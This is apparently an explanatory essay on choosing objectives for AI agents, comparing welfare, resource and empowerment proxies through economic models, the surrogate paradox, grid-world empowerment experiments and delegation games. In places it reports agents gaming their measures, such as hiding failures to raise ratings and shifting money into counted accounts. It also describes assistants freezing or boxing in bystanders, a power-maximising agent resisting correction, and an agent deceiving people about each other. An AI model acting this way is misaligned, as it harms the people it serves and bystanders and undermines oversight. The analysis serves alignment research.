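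Most training methods rule out these escapes. They give the agent a numerical reward, which can't rank A above B, B above C and C above A. When a neural network produces the reward, it usually also changes continuously with the network's inputs. A developer who trains a network to score resources or options has therefore met Kaplow and Shavell's assumptions, even without intending to. The unanimity test would have to be separate from the reward, for example as a requirement that the agent propose its plan and the alternatives to the people affected before acting.

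### How often such choices arise

The theorem shows only that a dominated choice exists somewhere among all possible outcomes, so a rule might never lead to one in practice. Chang, for instance, argues that in law and public policy, gathering enough information to discover that everyone would prefer another policy is so expensive that a rule with the unanimity test would almost always make the same choices as the crude rule without it.

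This is more reassuring when more people are affected. Suppose a rule's rankings have nothing to do with what people want, and each person is equally likely to prefer either of two outcomes, independently of the others. The chance that everyone prefers the outcome the rule rejects is one in two for an agent with a single principal, one in four for two people and about one in a thousand for ten. For a tax law that affects millions, it is practically zero.

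Real means-based rules do better than this calculation suggests, because more money or more options usually help. But these rules have more chances to fail when an agent searches widely. With ten people and a thousand alternatives, the same assumptions imply that on average about one alternative would be better for all ten than the outcome the rule selects. A human official who compares three policies is unlikely to have considered such an alternative, but a capable agent may well have considered and rejected one.

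The people most exposed to dominated choices are also the easiest to ask. Ruth's agent can tell her about both restaurants and let her pick, whereas an agent can't realistically find out whether millions of citizens would all prefer another policy. Once Ruth answers, her agent doesn't need to estimate how much better the excellent dish is. Asking works when she understands the choice and can judge it in time. It helps less with a twenty-year contract, or when the agent has already ranked the alternative last and so doesn't show it to her.

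The table shows when domination is possible. "Known" goals are those the people actually have. Where goals are unknown, each possible goal considered is one of the cases compared.

| Are goals known? | People | How the agent ranks outcomes | Can it choose a dominated outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | One | By the number of options | Yes, unless wanting each single option and nothing else counts as a goal |
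| No | One | By the average of the best attainable result over possible goals, all with positive weight | No, for the goals in the average |
| No | One or many | By money, where people can buy all they care about and Fisher's other conditions hold | No |
| No | Many | By a score that rises with each person's chance of attaining each possible goal | No, though people may all lose on the goals they actually have |
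| Yes | One | By a continuous score that depends on more than her welfare | Yes, and she may meet such choices often |
| Yes | Many | By a continuous score that depends on more than their welfare | Yes, but less often the more people there are and the more their wishes differ |
| Yes | Many | By means, unless everyone prefers another available outcome | No, but the agent has to learn what they prefer |
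| Yes | One or many | By a score that depends only on welfare and rises with each person's | No |

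## Which target does better when welfare is partly observed

An agent that maximises everyone's welfare never picks one outcome when they all prefer another, but the agent's developers can't observe all of Ruth's welfare. They can train the agent on the part they do observe or on her means, and either target will reward some of the wrong things. Economists use a model to compare such imperfect measures, originally built to study employees whose pay depends on results.

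### What a distorted measure is worth

Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, describes how the retailer Sears paid mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profit on the repairs customers authorised. The mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Paying for results can also work well in a narrow job that is easy to monitor, such as fitting windscreens. Gibbons cites a firm whose windscreen fitters did more work once it paid them by the piece.

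Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers. *Distortion* reflects how much the actions that raise the measure differ from those that help the principal, and *risk* reflects how much the measure varies for reasons outside the agent's control.

In the model, the agent chooses how much effort $a_i$ to put into each of several activities. A unit of activity $i$ adds $f_i$ to the principal's welfare and $g_i$ to the measure. The lists $f$ and $g$ are the *gradients* of welfare and of the measure. Effort costs half the sum of the squares of the $a_i$, and the developers reward the agent with $b$ points for each point of the measure. The agent then does best by choosing $a_i = b\,g_i$. Welfare minus the cost of effort is

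$$b\,(f \cdot g) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,b^2 |g|^2,$$

where $f \cdot g$ is the sum of the products $f_i g_i$, and $|g|^2$ is the sum of the squares of the $g_i$. The best weight is $b = (f \cdot g)/|g|^2$, which gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{|g|^2}.$$

A measure that matched welfare exactly would give $\tfrac{1}{2}|f|^2$. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that the ratio of the two is the squared cosine of the angle between $f$ and $g$. Only the measure's direction matters, because the developers can adjust $b$ to compensate for its size.

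Suppose Ruth's agent can find cheap fares for her visits, cut her household bills and keep her in touch with old friends. All three help her equally, so $f = (1,1,1)$. A survey about her travel measures only the fares, while her bank balance reflects the fares and the bills.

Suppose instead that the agent can find cheap fares, keep Ruth in touch with friends, or move her money from accounts that the score ignores into accounts that it counts. Moving money does nothing for Ruth, so $f = (1,1,0)$, but it raises the score twice as fast as finding fares does.

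| What helps Ruth | Measure | Best weight | Gain to Ruth after costs | Share of the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fares, bills, friends | Travel survey (1,0,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 33% |
| Fares, bills, friends | Bank balance (1,1,0) | 1 | 1.0 | 67% |
| Fares, bills, friends | Welfare itself (1,1,1) | 1 | 1.5 | 100% |
| Fares, friends | Travel survey (1,0,0) | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Fares, friends | Money in counted accounts (1,0,2) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 10% |
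| Fares, friends | Welfare itself (1,1,0) | 1 | 1.0 | 100% |

The resource measure is twice as good as the survey in one setting and five times worse in the other. Its results improve because it counts more of the things that help Ruth, but suffer because it also rewards something that doesn't help her.

A short formula gives the point where the ranking changes. Let a survey register $k$ useful activities, and let a resource measure register $m$ of them but also pay $z$ for a useless one. The survey yields $k/2$ and the resource measure yields $\tfrac{1}{2}m^2/(m+z^2)$, so the resource measure is better when

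$$z^2 < \frac{m(m-k)}{k}.$$

If the resource measure registers two useful activities and the survey registers one, the resource measure does better until its reward for the useless activity exceeds about 1.4. If both register the same number, any reward for useless activity makes the resource measure worse than the survey.

The gradient $(1,0,2)$ could also describe a bad welfare measure. If an agent can raise Ruth's ratings by hiding its failures, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis, those ratings reward a useless activity too. So the model doesn't show that either kind of target is better in general. A developer has to ask what each measure would reward this agent for doing.

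### Weight, correlation and noise

The table assumes that the developers choose the best weight. If they gave the money in counted accounts a weight of 1, the agent would spend one unit of effort on fares and two on moving money. Ruth would gain 1 point and lose 2.5, a net loss of 1.5. Any weight above 0.4 would make her worse off than having no agent. The developers need to know $f \cdot g$ to find the best weight, so they need to know something about what helps her even if they train the agent only on her money.

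Gibbons uses Baker's model to explain why a measure should not be chosen by how closely it has moved with Ruth's welfare in the past. A firm's accounting earnings and its share price can be highly correlated because both follow the business cycle. But earnings don't reflect the long-run actions that the share price does, so a manager paid on earnings will neglect those actions. Similarly, Ruth's balance and her mood might both follow the stock market, even though nothing the agent does to raise the balance improves her mood.

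Noise matters more for a human adviser than for a program. A person who dislikes risk wants compensation for pay that depends on luck, and this changes the gain to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\frac{(f \cdot g)^2}{|g|^2 + r\sigma^2},$$

where $r$ is the adviser's aversion to risk and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the measure. In the second setting, the survey's gain falls to 0.1, level with a noise-free count of her money, once $r\sigma^2$ reaches 4. A trained program needs no such compensation, although a noisy reward slows its learning. This removes one reason that employers have for preferring a steady financial measure to a fickle survey. It doesn't remove the distortion, because, as Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, had already shown, contracts based on something other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the ideal even when the agent is indifferent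 to risk.

### Activities that interact and agents that push hard

The model also assumes that each activity takes the same effort and that doing one doesn't make the others easier or harder. Budde drops this assumption in an example with two activities, only one of which helps the principal, and a measure that rewards both equally. If the activities are independent, the measure achieves half of the possible gain. If doing one makes the other easier, as compiling tables of fares does for booking Ruth's visits, it achieves three quarters. If the two compete for the agent's time to the same degree, the share falls to one quarter. Schnedler (2003), in *On the Prudence of Rewarding A While Hoping For B*, adds that when activities take different amounts of effort and the agent dislikes risk, a deliberately biased measure can do better than an unbiased one.

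A more serious omission concerns capable agents. If we divide the effort penalty by the agent's capability, $\kappa$, every gain in the table is multiplied by $\kappa$. An agent ten times as capable would be ten times as useful on any of these measures, and the ranking would never change.

This happens because $f$ stays the same however far the agent goes. In reality, cutting Ruth's bills helps until the agent starts turning off her heating. Suppose that in the first setting, $a_2$ units of bill-cutting also lose her $0.1\,a_2^2$ points through discomfort, and the developers keep the weight at 1.

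| Capability | Gain with the bank balance | Gain with the travel survey |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |
| 15 | −7.5 | 7.5 |

Developers who used a weak agent to compare the measures would choose the balance, but a stronger agent trained on it would leave Ruth worse off than if she had no agent. The developers could lower the weight as agents become more capable, but only if they foresaw the cold rooms.

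The survey does well in this table because the example assumes that cheap fares have no such drawback. In Baker's model, an activity that the measure misses gets no effort but is otherwise unaffected. But in the theorems about incomplete proxies, a strong agent takes resources away from whatever the measure misses, including parts of welfare that a survey leaves out. Baker's model is therefore a reasonable guide for an agent that adds a little to Ruth's life, but not for one that could rearrange it.

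### When the agent will find out later

The model also leaves out time. Ruth's agent may know little about her wishes today and much more next year, which makes it useful to preserve options that would otherwise be wasted. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies this in an assistance game where the person reveals the true reward function in full at some random time. The agent can't learn anything about it earlier or influence when the person reveals it.

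One illustration is a taxi driver between customers. The driver doesn't know the next destination, so it is sensible to wait somewhere convenient for many likely passengers. Once a passenger gets in, the driver takes the best route.

Turner and colleagues prove that the best policy before the revelation maximises the sum of two terms. The first is the reward the agent expects to collect in the meantime, averaged over its uncertainty. The second is the discounted POWER of the state it will be in when it learns the truth, which is its average ability to achieve the possible goals from there. If the person has a fixed chance $p$ of speaking at each step, the agent can treat the problem as an ordinary one with the reward

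$$R'(s) = (1-p)\,\bar{R}(s) + p\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)\big],$$

where $\bar{R}$ is the average reward function, and with a discount factor of $(1-p)\gamma$. This is far easier to solve than the original game.

The formula gives future ability more weight than it appears to. When $\gamma$ is 0.99, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100, so even a 1% chance of learning the goal at each step makes the two parts about equally important.

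Consider again the choice between the seaside flat and the deposit account. Suppose the flat is worth an expected 0.5 a year to Ruth and she can never leave it. She can instead rent a room worth 0.3 a year and keep her money in the account. If she works out which of two other flats she wants, the agent will buy the better one, worth 2/3 a year on average. Both stay on the market. With a yearly discount factor of 0.9, the average yearly worth of waiting is

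$$\frac{0.03 + 0.6\,p}{0.1 + 0.9\,p}.$$

This exceeds 0.5 when $p$ is above about 13%, so the agent should wait if it expects an answer within seven and a half years on average. Waiting is worth 0.6 at $p = 50\%$ but only 0.41 at 5%, in which case the agent should buy the seaside flat based on its present estimate.

Turner and colleagues then tested an existing method that discourages side effects, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP). AUP subtracts a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward. The penalty is based on how much each action, compared with doing nothing, changes the agent's ability to pursue a set of randomly generated goals (20 in these experiments).

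Turner and colleagues used two small grid worlds in which an agent earned a reward of 1 for being at a goal square. In one, taking the direct route pushed a crate irreversibly into a corner. In the other, the agent could bump into a person pacing back and forth. They scored each agent as though it learned the true goal after ten steps and pursued it perfectly from then on. The baseline agent maximised only the ordinary reward, and neither agent saw the goals used for scoring.

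| Goal revealed after ten steps | AUP's average advantage, crate | AUP's average advantage, pacing person |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal square without the side effect | 472 | 495 |
| The exact opposite | −2 | −20 |
| 1,000 random goals | 15.6 | 1.2 |

For scale, a reward of 1 at every step forever would total 250. The large advantages in the first row are unsurprising, as Turner and colleagues say, because AUP's designers built it to pass these tests. The second row is more informative, since the AUP agent lost little even when the person wanted the reverse. On random goals, the AUP agent did better 78% of the time in the crate world but only 49% of the time with the pacing person, and Turner and colleagues don't know why the results differ.

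The experiments support keeping options open while an objective is provisional, but they test the theorem only loosely, because AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, whereas under the theorem the agent should gain ability if it can. Turner and colleagues acknowledge they have not derived AUP from their game. They also say the distribution over possible goals is hard to specify in practice, so the developers still need some idea of what Ruth might want.

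The theorem is about the agent's ability, not Ruth's. This is harmless in the model, because she will reveal her wishes whatever the agent does, and the agent will then serve them. Turner and colleagues warn that in a shared environment, an agent that maximises its own POWER may prevent people from correcting it or go where they can't easily reach it.

### When a better score means a worse life

Both kinds of target can fail in another way. Medical researchers often judge a treatment by a *surrogate*, something they can measure sooner than the outcome they care about, such as blood pressure instead of survival. *Criteria for surrogate end points* (Chen, Geng and Jia, 2007) defines the *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves the surrogate and improving the surrogate improves the outcome, yet the treatment makes the outcome worse.

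This can happen because the treatment also affects the outcome by another route. When Ruth's agent replaced her old friend with a better-paying tenant, her income rose, which was good for her, but she lost the friendship. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) gives a medical example in which a treatment lowers everyone's risk of stroke, and a lower risk of stroke lengthens everyone's life, but the treatment still kills some patients.

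The paradox can also arise when the action affects the outcome only through the surrogate. Ju and Geng (2010), in *Criteria for surrogate end points based on causal distributions*, trace it to unobserved factors that affect both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose the agent moves Ruth's savings into accounts that pay more interest but charge for early withdrawal. In ten months of the year, this gives her an extra £100 to spend. In the other two, something breaks or she has to travel at short notice, and the charges leave her with £200 less.

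| | Ordinary month | Expensive month | Monthly average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of months | 10 | 2 | |
| Change in money to spend | +£100 | −£200 | +£50 |
| Value of an extra £100 | 1 point | 10 points | 2.5 points |
| Change in welfare | +1 point | −20 points | −2.5 points |

The accounts raise Ruth's spending money by £50 a month on average, and an extra £100 is worth 2.5 points to her on average. A developer who multiplied the two would predict a gain of 1.25 points a month. Ruth instead loses 2.5 points a month, because the agent takes money from her in the months when she needs it most. More money is good for her in every month, so a study of whether money benefits Ruth would not reveal the problem.

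The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how the two quantities vary together. Here the covariance is −3.75 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that the direction of a treatment's effect on the true outcome can't be predicted from the directions of the two separate effects. So Ruth's developers can't justify an action solely with evidence that it raises a measure and that the measure is good for her.

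*Novel Criteria to Exclude the Surrogate Paradox and Their Optimalities* (2016) proposes conditions that rule out the paradox and can be tested because they involve only observed data. In Ruth's example, the paradox would be ruled out if the accounts affected her only through her spending money and raised it in every kind of month. The developers could check the second condition by looking at expensive months separately instead of at the yearly average.

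A partial welfare measure is also a surrogate. An agent might cheer Ruth up on most evenings with amusing messages and upset her on the few evenings when she is anxious about her health. Her average mood would rise while her life got worse. An advantage of money is that the developers can easily record when the agent gave it and took it, but they still need to know which months mattered to her.

### Mixing the two kinds of target

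Each target can register things the other misses, so developers may want to use both. Baker's model shows when this helps. Suppose the agent's work on fares and bills helps Ruth, but moving money doesn't. The developers have a travel survey, $(1,0,0)$, and a savings score that excludes travel, $(0,1,1)$. The survey alone, with a weight of 1, yields a gain of 0.5, and the score alone, with a weight of one half, yields 0.25. If the developers use both with those weights, the agent puts an effort of 1 into fares, 0.5 into bills and 0.5 into moving money, and the gain is 0.75.

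However, mixing the survey with the resource measure gains nothing in the two settings at the start of this section. In one, the bank balance already registers the fares, so the best weight on the survey is zero. In the other, with the counted accounts, the resource measure adds only a useless activity to what the survey registers, so the best weight on the resource measure is zero. A second measure is worth including only if it registers something useful that the first one misses, or helps to offset a reward for something useless.

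Another kind of mixture treats human power as a limit instead of a goal. Heitzig and Potham mention that an agent could pursue some other objective provided long-term human power never falls, or never falls below its starting level. They warn that this condition may be impossible to satisfy. Ruth's power, for example, will probably decline with age whatever the agent does. A strict limit could also forbid the long visit that uses up her savings.

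The middle ground that Heitzig and Potham suggest between their approach and assistance games would change their formula for individual power by weighting each possible goal $g$ by its current probability $w_g$, which the agent updates by Bayes' rule:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g w_g\, C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The agent can show Ruth either three flats near her daughter or nineteen in towns she has never considered. If she is equally likely to want any of the 22, and reliably picks the one she wants, the nineteen flats score higher because there is an 86% chance that they include it. If the agent then sees her looking up the shops in her daughter's town, which is three times as likely if she wants to live there, the odds in favour of the nearby flats rise from 3:19 to 9:19. A second such search raises them to 27:19. There is now a 59% chance that the flat she wants is one of the nearby ones, so the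 agent shows her those.

Heitzig and Potham propose moving between the two approaches by adjusting how fast the agent learns and unlearns. If each search counted for half as much evidence, with the factor of three replaced by its square root, the agent would need four searches to change its mind. If searches counted for nothing, it would remain goal-agnostic. Unlearning could mean shifting the weights slightly back towards equality each month, so that the agent still gives some weight to other towns in case Ruth's daughter moves. This also keeps every weight above zero, which protects Ruth from dominated choices among the goals considered.

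Heitzig and Potham have not tested the proposal. One difficulty is that the weights represent how likely a person is to have a goal, not how much the goal matters to them. If Ruth is equally likely to want a window seat and a home near her daughter, the measure assigns equal value to making either possible. Correcting this would require estimating how much each goal contributes to her welfare, as in an assistance game.

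They also recommend against maximising their own measure too hard, because it will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a full maximiser could push those aspects to undesirable levels. Their agent instead chooses actions at random, with higher-scoring actions more likely. The parameter $\beta_r$ sets how strongly the agent favours higher scores. An action scoring one bit higher is $2^{\beta_r}$ times as likely, which is twice as likely at $\beta_r = 1$ and about a thousand times as likely at $\beta_r = 10$. The same precaution makes sense for an agent that acts on an uncertain estimate of welfare.

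How much weight an agent gives to means rather than welfare should depend on what it knows and what it can still undo. If Ruth has just sold her house and the agent barely knows her, the agent should give more weight to keeping her money available, especially if she is likely to decide soon what she wants and a purchase couldn't be reversed.

The mixture should give more weight to welfare once the agent is unlikely to learn much more by waiting, or when the opportunity won't last. If Ruth is 85, has said for years that she wants a long stay with her daughter, and is still well enough to travel, the agent should book it. Her savings might be useful for other goals later, but if the agent keeps waiting for better evidence, she could become too frail to go.

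## When more than one person is affected

When Ruth's agent books a long stay with her daughter, hardly anyone else loses by it. Some other things it could get for her are *rival*, meaning that the more one person has, the less is left for others. Suppose her building has a single guest room. An agent that aims to keep her options open could reserve it for every weekend of the year, at no cost, so that her daughter can come whenever she likes. Her neighbour Tom, a bystander, could then never have weekend guests stay there.

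Influence is partly rival too. Suppose the residents' committee has five members, each with one vote and equally likely to vote either way. Each member's vote decides the outcome 37.5% of the time. If Ruth's agent persuades one member to give her his vote, her two votes decide the outcome 75% of the time, and the other three members' votes each decide it only 25% of the time.

A score based on Ruth's options or influence would rise in both cases. A score based directly on her welfare might rise too, unless her welfare includes some concern for her neighbours.

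### A box in the hallway

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds in which three programs act as a user, a bystander and an assistant. The user and the bystander each earn a reward for reaching a goal square, and in some grids they must touch a key first. They can stand on the same square and their rewards are independent, so both can succeed. The assistant can't see either goal, and its reward depends only on how much control or choice the user has.

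In one grid, the user starts boxed into a corner while the bystander can leave through a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to push a box into the hallway, which gave the user more room but shut the bystander in. The user would have gained just as much if the assistant had stepped aside. The assistant could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it had no incentive to.

The same thing happened on three more grids, each with a different assistant. The first could push boxes but not pull them, and it helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. The second had no body and could move any box from a distance. The third could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and did so more often as training went on. Yang and colleagues tried four objectives, including an estimate of effective empowerment and the spread of end states used in AvE, and the assistant harmed the bystander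 under all four.

They designed these grids by hand to include a bottleneck, and they say the harm doesn't occur in every layout. To test whether the harm depended on the people's goals, they made 110 variants of the hallway grid with the key and the goals in different places. The assistant that maximised the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't push the box there. So the harm came from the layout, not from a conflict between the two people's goals. But all 110 variants had the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so they don't show how often the harm would occur in other layouts.

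### What counts as disempowering a bystander

The November 2025 version of the paper presented this as a problem with goal-agnostic objectives. The version current in July 2026, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, has a different emphasis because it also tests an assistant that pursues the user's goal.

It defines disempowerment by comparison. Let $J_B(\pi)$ be the total empowerment the bystander can expect over time, with later moments discounted, while the assistant follows policy $\pi$. An assistant with policy $\pi_A$ disempowers the bystander, relative to a reference assistant, if

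$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0.$$

A theorem then gives a condition under which this must happen. Call an action a *local trade-off* if, compared with an alternative, it raises the user's expected empowerment by at least $\delta_U$ and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Blocking the hallway is an example. Let $\eta$ be how much more the assistant chooses such actions, in total, than the reference assistant does. Let $\epsilon_{\text{out}}$ be the most that everything else it does differently can give back to the bystander. Then

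$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon_{\text{out}},$$

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon_{\text{out}}$. If it makes four more of these choices than the reference assistant, each costs the bystander half a bit, and its other actions give back at most one bit, he loses at least one bit overall.

The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which are that the assistant often makes harmful choices and that nothing else makes up for them. The user's gain, $\delta_U$, explains why an assistant would make such choices, but it doesn't appear in the bound. How often real assistants meet these conditions is a question for experiments.

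### Serving a goal can be worse than serving options

For the revised paper, Yang and colleagues generated 400 layouts on a five-by-five grid. They tested four levels of capability: pushing adjacent boxes, pushing and pulling them, moving any box, and moving any box as well as freezing the bystander. At each level, one assistant maximised the user's empowerment and another tried to get the user to her goal. They compared both with an assistant that acted at random.

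The most capable assistant disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it pursued the user's goal and in 27% when it maximised her empowerment. The other combinations of capability and objective fell between these two rates.

Empowerment, which the first version of the paper had singled out, did far better here than the more conventional objective. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that the gap has to do with freezing. This could be because people in these grids can't walk through each other. An assistant rewarded when the user reaches a particular square gains by freezing anyone about to cross her path, and it loses no reward if he stays frozen. An assistant rewarded for giving her many places to go has no single path to clear, and a bystander who stands still may get in her way as much as one who moves. This can only be a difference of degree, because the empowerment assistant in the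 earlier hand-made grid also learned to freeze people.

Wrong guesses about the goal are an unlikely explanation. The main text says the goal-directed assistant infers what the user wants, but in the appendix it observes her goal directly. An agent that knows exactly what Ruth wants and cares about nothing else can treat Tom purely as an obstacle.

Neither percentage estimates how often assistants harm people in ordinary life. The procedure that generates the layouts boxes the user in at the start and keeps the remaining boxes off the bystander's path, so the user has a lot to gain from changes and the bystander has a lot to lose. The comparison with a random assistant may also hide some harm. A random assistant that can freeze people will sometimes do so, and another assistant can pass the test by leaving the bystander no worse off than the random one does, even if the bystander would have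 been better off with no assistant.

### Adding the bystander to the objective

One remedy is to have the assistant maximise the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Van der Heiden and colleagues proposed this *joint empowerment* in 2020 to help teams of agents coordinate. Yang and colleagues tried it on the 106 variants of the hallway grid in which the original objective had disempowered the bystander. It increased his empowerment in 52% of them and had no significant effect in the rest.

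Yang and colleagues had expected this simple fix to fall short and were surprised by the result. But across the 106 variants, the user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant that served only her, while the bystander earned significantly more. They leave open whether that is a fault, since it depends on whose interests the assistant ought to serve. They add that with many bystanders, the assistant would have to know what each of them can do.

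Another weakness of a sum of bits is that it doesn't depend on who has them. If Ruth already has many options and Tom has few, an action that gives her one more bit and takes half a bit from him counts as an improvement.

### Combining the power of many people

Heitzig and Potham designed their population measure to reject trades like that. If $I_h$ is the individual power of person $h$ in bits, the power of the whole group is

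$$P = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h}.$$

Each person adds a term to the sum, and the term shrinks as that person gains power. The group does better when the sum is smaller, so it gains most from helping the person with the least power, whose term is largest. The number $\xi$, which must be above zero, sets how strongly the measure favours that person.

The formula follows from requirements on how a group measure should behave. The measure must treat people alike, rise with each person's power, and rise when power moves from someone with more to someone with less, provided the transfer doesn't reverse their positions. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave it unchanged, because it is meant to track disempowerment.

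Suppose Ruth starts with three bits of empowerment and Tom with one. The agent can reserve the guest room for Ruth all year, or it can set up a rota that reduces her empowerment by half a bit and increases Tom's by one.

| | Ruth | Tom | Sum of bits | Group power with ξ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 3 | 1 | 4 | 1.91 |
| Ruth has the room all year | 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.99 |
| Rota | 2.5 | 2 | 4.5 | 3.42 |

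The two plans score equally on the sum of bits, and both score higher than the present arrangement. The group measure ranks the rota first and the year-long reservation last.

The measure especially protects a person's last bit, the choice between two options. Heitzig and Potham prove that if $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$, raising $k$ people from one bit each to any level can't make up for taking another person from one bit to zero. With $\xi = 2$, $k$ can be up to three. Four people with one bit each contribute $4 \times \tfrac14 = 1$ to the sum. If one of them drops to zero, that person alone contributes 1, so the sum is above 1 however powerful the other three become.

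They admit that this may seem extreme but defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. Yet the protection is weaker than a right, because gains to enough other people can outweigh one person's loss. With four others instead of three, this happens if each of them goes from one bit to slightly more than two. With a thousand others, each needs to gain only a little over 0.002 bits. To protect one person's last choice against any gain to a thousand others, $\xi$ would have to be about 10, and the measure would then depend almost entirely on the least powerful.

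The formula usually favours dividing resources equally between two people, unless power rises so steeply with resources that half the total gives each person very little. If £4,000 buys one stairlift and £2,000 buys nothing useful, the agent would give the whole sum to either Ruth or Tom. But when smaller sums are useful, the agent would also give Ruth's savings to any neighbour with less power than she has. That might suit a city's housing service, but Ruth would be unlikely to see the agent as acting for her.

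For an agent with one principal, the measure makes more sense as a limit. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the agent serve its principal but not let the group's long-term power fall. If the figures in the table were permanent, the limit would rule out the year-long reservation. It would still allow a loss to Tom if others gained enough, because it applies to the group and not to each member.

Adding a person also lowers the group's score, because everyone whose power is finite adds a positive term to the sum. A group of four people with three bits of power each scores 4, and a group of five such people scores 3.68. An agent designed to count newcomers would therefore have a reason to discourage a couple from having a child, however well the child would fare. Heitzig and Potham expect problems of population ethics to arise in very large settings, as they do in welfare theory.

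Heitzig and Potham also foresee that an agent could deceive people about each other. Suppose Ruth and Tom would each pay towards a shared car if they expected the other to pay, but each correctly expects the other to refuse. An agent could increase the power of both by telling each that the other has already agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the agent for any gap between what people believe about one another and what its own model predicts.

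### Welfare needs weights too

An agent that aims at the welfare of several people also has to decide how much each person's gains and losses count. One difficulty is comparing utilities between people. Multiplying all of Ruth's utilities by ten doesn't change the preferences they represent, so her preferences can't determine how one point of her utility compares with one point of Tom's.

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) shows how the scale on which agents are scored can change the outcome even when every agent is faithful. In a *delegation game*, each of several principals has one agent, and only the agents act. Suppose Ruth's and Tom's agents must agree on when a shared minibus runs, and Ruth's developers happen to score her agent out of 100 while Tom's score his out of 10.

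| | Ruth's welfare | Tom's welfare | Total welfare | Total of the agents' scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evening service | 6 | 2 | 8 | 60 + 2 = 62 |
| Daytime service | 4 | 8 | 12 | 40 + 8 = 48 |

Each agent ranks the services as its principal does. If the agents cooperate perfectly and maximise the total of their own scores, they choose the evening service, which has the lower total welfare. Sourbut and colleagues prove that perfectly aligned and perfectly capable agents always reach an outcome that can't be improved for one principal without harming another. Such agents are sure to reach the highest total welfare only if every agent's scale is the same multiple of its principal's.

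Heitzig and Potham think power has an advantage here. A person's capability to attain a goal always lies between 0 and 1, so nobody can dominate the total by having enormous desires. But the list of goals still affects how much weight each person gets. If it contains two trivially different versions of each of Ruth's goals, her power rises by one bit. With $\xi = 2$, her term in the sum then falls to a quarter of its size, and the agent treats her as needing less help. Kaplow and Shavell's theorem also implies that the group measure can rank one outcome above another that everyone prefers.

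Both approaches require the developer to judge how to compare people. The developer does this by choosing the scales and weights in a welfare objective, or $\xi$ and the list of goals in a power objective.

### Faithful agents and bad outcomes

Tom would no longer be a bystander if he had an agent of his own, but that wouldn't guarantee that he or Ruth does well. Sourbut and colleagues give the example of two self-driving cars that can each take a motorway or a beach road. The motorway is worth 6 to a passenger and the beach road 2. If both cars take the same road, congestion lowers the value to each passenger by 3 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road.

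Each car's passenger does better on the motorway, whatever the other car does. If both cars serve their passengers faithfully, both take the motorway and each passenger gets 3. If one took the beach road instead, the average would be 4. Both passengers would average 4 if the cars alternated who took the beach road each day, but they would need some way to make and keep such an agreement.

The loss can be much larger. Suppose Ruth's and Tom's agents can each book the guest room only when needed or reserve it as often as the rules allow. If both hold back, each principal gets 100 points. If only one holds back, that agent's principal gets 0 and the other gets 101. If neither does, each gets 1. Whatever the other agent does, each agent gains a point for its principal by reserving as much as it can, so both do, and each principal gets 1 point instead of 100. Sourbut and colleagues prove that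 in games with two agents and two actions each, agents that are perfectly loyal and individually competent can still lose almost the entire range of possible welfare.

Having similar interests isn't enough either. Suppose Tom's and Ruth's agents each name a number of shared outings, from 2 to 100, and the lower number is how many take place. Tom and Ruth each get one point per outing, but whoever's agent named the higher number loses two points to the other. Their interests are nearly the same, since their scores never differ by more than four points. But if Tom's agent names 100, Ruth's does better with 99, which earns her 101 points. Tom's agent then does better with 98, and so on down to two outings, the only stable result. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, the agents' preferences become ever more alike as the number of actions grows, while the share of welfare lost approaches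 100%.

Sourbut and colleagues measure how well agents cooperate separately, as the share of the gap between the worst stable outcome and the best possible one that the agents close. Communication, binding commitments and shared norms could all help to close it. In simulations with small random games, the principals' welfare rose with the agents' loyalty, their individual competence, the similarity of their preferences and their ability to cooperate. Loyalty and similar preferences mattered more than the two kinds of ability. They attribute this to how easy it is to coordinate in small games.

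Better cooperation between agents benefits the people they represent. Ruth's and Tom's agents could agree to give them the guest room on alternate weekends. This would be ideal for both, but a third neighbour without an agent would never get to use the room. Delegation games leave this case out because everyone whose welfare counts in them has an agent.

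## What trained and deployed language models have shown

Most of the agents discussed so far have been small programs on grids or players in mathematical games. Language models already write code and advise people about their lives, so they offer evidence closer to Ruth's case. What a result means depends on how researchers used the proxy. They may train a model on it, which changes the model. They may put it in a finished model's instructions, in which case the result also reflects how the model interprets instructions. Or they may only measure it while the model pursues something else.

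### Finishing what is easy to predict

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* describes Empower, a method that trains a language model on a proxy for human empowerment. The model suggests code to a programmer as she types. Such assistants often start well, then wrongly predict what she wants and write a long block of code that she has to repair. Empower trains the assistant to write the predictable part and stop where her next choice is hard to predict, so she makes that choice herself.

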